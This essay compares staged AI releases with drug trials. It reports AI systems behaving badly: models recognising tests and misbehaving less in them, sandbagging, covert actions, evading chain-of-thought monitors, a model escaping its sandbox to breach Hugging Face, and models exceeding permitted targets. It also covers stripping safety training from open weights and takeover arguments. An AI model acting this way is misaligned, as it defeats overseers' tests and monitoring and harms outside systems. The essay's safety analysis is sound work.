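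- Experience with earlier subjects carries over. Monkeys tolerated TGN1412 because their immune cells differed from ours.
- The subject does not alter the reading. A patient who skips tablets makes a sound dose look too low.
- Someone will stop. In Rennes, five volunteers took a sixth dose the morning after another had gone into hospital.

### What the readings miss

Test scores are surrogate measures of the harm a capable model might do. Drug regulators also rely on surrogates, but they have had much longer to learn which ones work. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the example of liver damage. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have learned to detect the damage, rate its severity and estimate how often it happens. Regulators therefore know where to look for most of the risk.

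Nobody has a comparable list for the most advanced AI models, and nobody can estimate the probability of many of the harms people can imagine. Testers look for the dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing to bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. OpenAI similarly had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o.

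Some capability tests measure something close to the actual harm. A model that finds unknown security flaws in a test can probably find them in real systems. Quick tests of biological knowledge measure something further from the harm.

The condition is easier to meet for autonomy, because a company can often count the harm directly, such as deleted files, unauthorised payments or, for driverless cars, crashes. The count is still incomplete if reviewers miss mistakes, or if an agent introduces a software fault that causes no trouble for a year.

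### Models that recognise a test

Patients can make a phenytoin blood test misleading by taking their tablets faithfully only in the days before it, even though measuring the drug doesn't change how much is in the sample. An AI model could produce a similarly misleading result if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently because of that. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

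*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect judgment scores 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors, reaching 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.87 for Google and 0.83 for OpenAI. The models were asked directly, so these figures don't measure how often a model considers whether a session is real use without being prompted, or whether it then acts differently. The choice of real sessions also affects the scores, because all the models tended to judge sessions written by Claude models as more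 like real use.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the best-known evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The researchers trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding a broken rule or underperforming on purpose. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

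This could mislead a company. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it thinks it is being tested and in 10 per cent otherwise. If it wrongly suspects a test 20 per cent of the time in real use, it will misbehave in 8.2 per cent of real cases.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
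| 95% | 1.5% | 8.2% |

As the model gets better at recognizing tests, it appears almost four times safer, but its users see no improvement. A company that gave the model more autonomy because of these test results would be responding only to its improved ability to recognize tests.

Models also mention tests often enough to worry evaluators. Li and colleagues cite Apollo's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes). A forum post, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, puts the rate at 10 to 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in audits of its behaviour, up from 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. These figures come from different tests, so they don't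 show a single trend.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was safe because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The paper's experiments suggest that such remarks are a poor guide to whether a model recognises a test. In six openly available models, patterns of internal activity separated test questions from ordinary ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Whether a model mentioned a test on a particular question had little to do with how test-like its internal activity was.

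Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. They can study this by adjusting the model's internal activity to weaken that awareness, then checking whether its behaviour changes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found this made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some tests that tempted it to. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found only modest increases in certain kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with misuse, and little effect elsewhere (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*). The adjustment may also have weakened the model's ability to recognise people trying to misuse it, an ability that would be useful outside tests too.

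*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. This suggests, reassuringly, that such remarks don't signal a change in behaviour. But Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the responses being compared may not differ much in how aware the model was of the test.

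Companies also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to underperform without being noticed, it succeeded. OpenAI attributes this mostly to testers instructing the model to evade monitoring, and says that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. Forkast adds that monitors that see only the model's actions work better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

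Building tests from records of real work partly avoids the problem of models recognizing that they're being tested, which helps when the step is a change in autonomy. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, and Astra's actions received about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor's. Tasks like these should look more natural to a model than a scenario invented to tempt it, although it might still notice that it's in a simulation.

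### Step size and waiting time

A small increase in computing power doesn't always have a small effect on capability, because a model's success rate on whole tasks can jump. The company usually learns of a jump only after training the model.

Autonomy seems easier to raise gradually because a person can add one permission at a time, but two permissions together can create a danger that neither creates alone. For example, an agent needs both access to someone's email and the ability to send messages before it can forward confidential letters to a stranger. Each permission may look like a small step, and testing either one alone would miss the danger.

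A company can choose to wait for the response, but the wait may be long. A physician's essay, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, says clinical trials take about six to seven years for a typical drug and 13 for cancer drugs. AI companies release new models only months apart, so they may not see a slow-developing harm until the next model is in use.

How long it takes to check whether a level of autonomy is safe depends on how rare the harm is. Frequent mistakes will show up within days. But ruling out serious harm in more than 1 in 10,000 tasks requires 30,000 tasks without serious harm, which would take an agent more than half a year at 1,000 tasks a week.

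### The Hugging Face breach

A doctor can usually measure a drug's level at almost no risk to the patient. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities can be riskier, because the testers have to let the model try to use those abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems after escaping the sandbox meant to contain them (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

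The test itself caused the harm, as can happen in a first trial of a new drug, where volunteers must take the dose to find out if it is safe. The harm occurred before any release, so limiting the model's release to a few users would not have helped, and safeguards have to be in place before the test begins.

OpenAI drew that conclusion, at least in part. According to its system card, the company isolated tests and training more strictly, then encrypted stored copies of the model once it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level. A monitor now checks all of the model's tool use and alerts people who can stop it. New versions must pass behavioural tests before staff can use them as programming agents, and staff use is restricted at first.

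OpenAI also used the incident to build a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra did so in none (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra's true rate could still be above zero, and a model that recognises the test might behave better in it than elsewhere. In a later revision of the system card, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings.

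### Why nobody can recall published weights

Withdrawing a model works only if the company still controls every copy. It gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights (its parameters), as OpenAI did with GPT-2. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can do with a model it hosts itself: monitor or limit its use, cut off a user, update the safeguards or shut the model down. The company can do none of these with a copy that someone else has downloaded.

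Neither drug makers nor developers who publish a model's weights can recover every copy of what they released, but leftover tablets run out, while anyone with the weights can keep them, make more copies or change the model. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's published model Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the versions that circulate later.

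Customers can sometimes weaken a hosted model's safeguards too, by paying for extra training on their own examples, but the company can notice the attempt and end their access.

Publishing weights also has safety benefits, because outside researchers can examine the model directly. Heidari and colleagues could look inside their six models only because developers had published them. A 2024 US government report, cited by Toh and Jain, concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions. Toh and Jain themselves support open weights for weaker models, whose misuse can do limited damage, but not for the most capable ones. This distinction is reasonable in principle, but in practice a company has to judge a model's dangers correctly before publishing it, because it can't undo the decision afterwards.

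### Harm that builds up without an alarming step

Even if a company can reverse every step, it needs a reason to do so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of changes, none of which looks dangerous.

Their argument is that companies stay responsive to people because they need workers and customers, and governments because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people some power even where their formal rights are weak. If AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, each company and government has a reason to use them, and those that refuse may fall behind. Institutions would then need people less and have less reason to serve them, even if no AI system rebelled or malfunctioned. These losses of power can also reinforce each other. Companies that depend less on workers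 may use their wealth to influence laws, and a public with less economic power will find those laws harder to change.

Ordinary monitoring is badly suited to detecting such a decline. If people's influence over an important decision fell by 5 per cent each year, the change from one year to the next would cause little alarm, but after 20 years only 36 per cent of the original influence would be left. Doctors can miss slow kidney damage from lithium in the same way. In both cases, it helps to compare the latest reading with the first one as well as the previous one.

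One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI systems did what their owners and users wanted, people could also ask them to watch for a loss of human influence and advise on how to prevent it. Supporters of the argument can reply that good advice doesn't remove the pressure to compete. A company owner may understand the long-term danger and still replace the staff with AI because a rival will.

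Sceptics can also point out that machines have taken over a great deal of work without leaving most people powerless, and that many countries extended the vote while industrialising. But factories still needed many workers, whose power came partly from their ability to strike, so this history is less reassuring if AI can replace most kinds of work at once.

The more serious weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure human influence. Kulveit and colleagues call for such measures, but a change like a fall in workers' share of national income could have many causes. Their paper describes a plausible way for human influence to decline, but doesn't estimate how likely the decline is or how fast it would happen. The paper still gives good reason to doubt that a series of releases, each safe on its own, will have a safe result overall.

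### Whether lessons from weaker models carry over

The main dispute about raising AI capability in steps is whether experience with one model prepares a company for the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI argues that it does. When the company held back GPT-2, it thought advanced AI might arrive in a sudden leap, but it now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore believes the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that successive releases give people outside the company time to adapt, and that their use reveals problems laboratory tests miss.

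Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing in its goals line by line, and they don't understand what those numbers will lead it to do in new circumstances. A model too weak to escape human control may behave well partly because it has no better option. The first model strong enough to overpower people would be in a situation that no earlier model had faced, and practice on weaker models can't substitute for that test. If its developers had made a mistake, nobody would be left to learn from it.

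The BIA 10-2474 trial gives some support to both positions. The lower doses gave little warning of the injuries at 50 mg a day, but they showed that a dose that high was unnecessary.

AI companies have learned from failures. OpenAI changed its training and monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, and those changes seem to have helped. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares can also argue that abilities may grow gradually enough for weaker models to make similar but survivable mistakes first, which would make the breach a useful warning.

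However, OpenAI learned these lessons after its long-running internal model had already broken through a barrier that stopped earlier models. Newer models also tend to be better at recognising tests, so the feedback may become less reliable as the stakes rise.

The central question is whether a fault that could cause an unrecoverable disaster will first appear in a milder, visible form. OpenAI's approach depends on this, but successful releases can't establish that it will happen, however many there are, because none of them tested a model that could have caused such a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on the fault staying hidden or changing at the critical point. Their argument shows that this could happen, but not that it would happen with every method of building AI.

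Experience carries over better when a company gives an existing model more autonomy. Copies of a model share the same weights, unlike patients, who differ in kidney function and liver enzymes, so what one copy does is good evidence about what the others will do in similar work. Sharing weights also means that an overlooked fault can affect every user at once.

### Who would stop

When an agent is given more autonomy, someone can usually stop it within seconds if they notice a problem in time. Increases in capability are harder to stop because companies are racing each other.

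Drug companies face competition too, but they can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this veto blocks bad drugs and leads companies to run more trials than they otherwise would. It also gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because their future profits depend on its approval of their next products. Most AI developers, by contrast, decide for themselves whether their tests are good enough.

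The physician's essay also recommends borrowing drug companies' statistical methods. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from a model, a company would need about 3,000 such groups to try and all of them to fail. The essay estimates that if each group spent a million dollars, the test would cost around 3 billion, roughly a hundred times the cost of a large drug trial. Even then, the result would apply only to the version tested and the methods the groups thought of.

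The essay also claims that safety and quality account for 50 to 90 per cent of the cost of developing a drug, but only a few per cent of the cost of developing AI. The difference is probably real but overstated, because the drug figure includes trials that also test whether the drug works, as well as spending on candidates that were abandoned because they didn't work.

Both works find important limits to the comparison:

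- Drug trials look for harm to the people who take the drug. They are not designed to find out whether someone could use it as a weapon against others.
- A drug is a defined substance, while a customer can change a model with further training or new tools, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product that needs new tests.
- An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf with little risk, but someone could steal an unreleased model.
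- A disaster involving thousands of deaths is near the upper limit of what drug regulators expect, and near the lower limit of what AI researchers call catastrophic.

Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and more experience with other kinds of regulation could make an approval system for AI workable. Their own evidence from medicine suggests that the veto is most useful before a product goes on sale. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. An AI regulator would depend heavily on such follow-up, because customers keep finding new uses for a model and new ways to extend its abilities long after its release.
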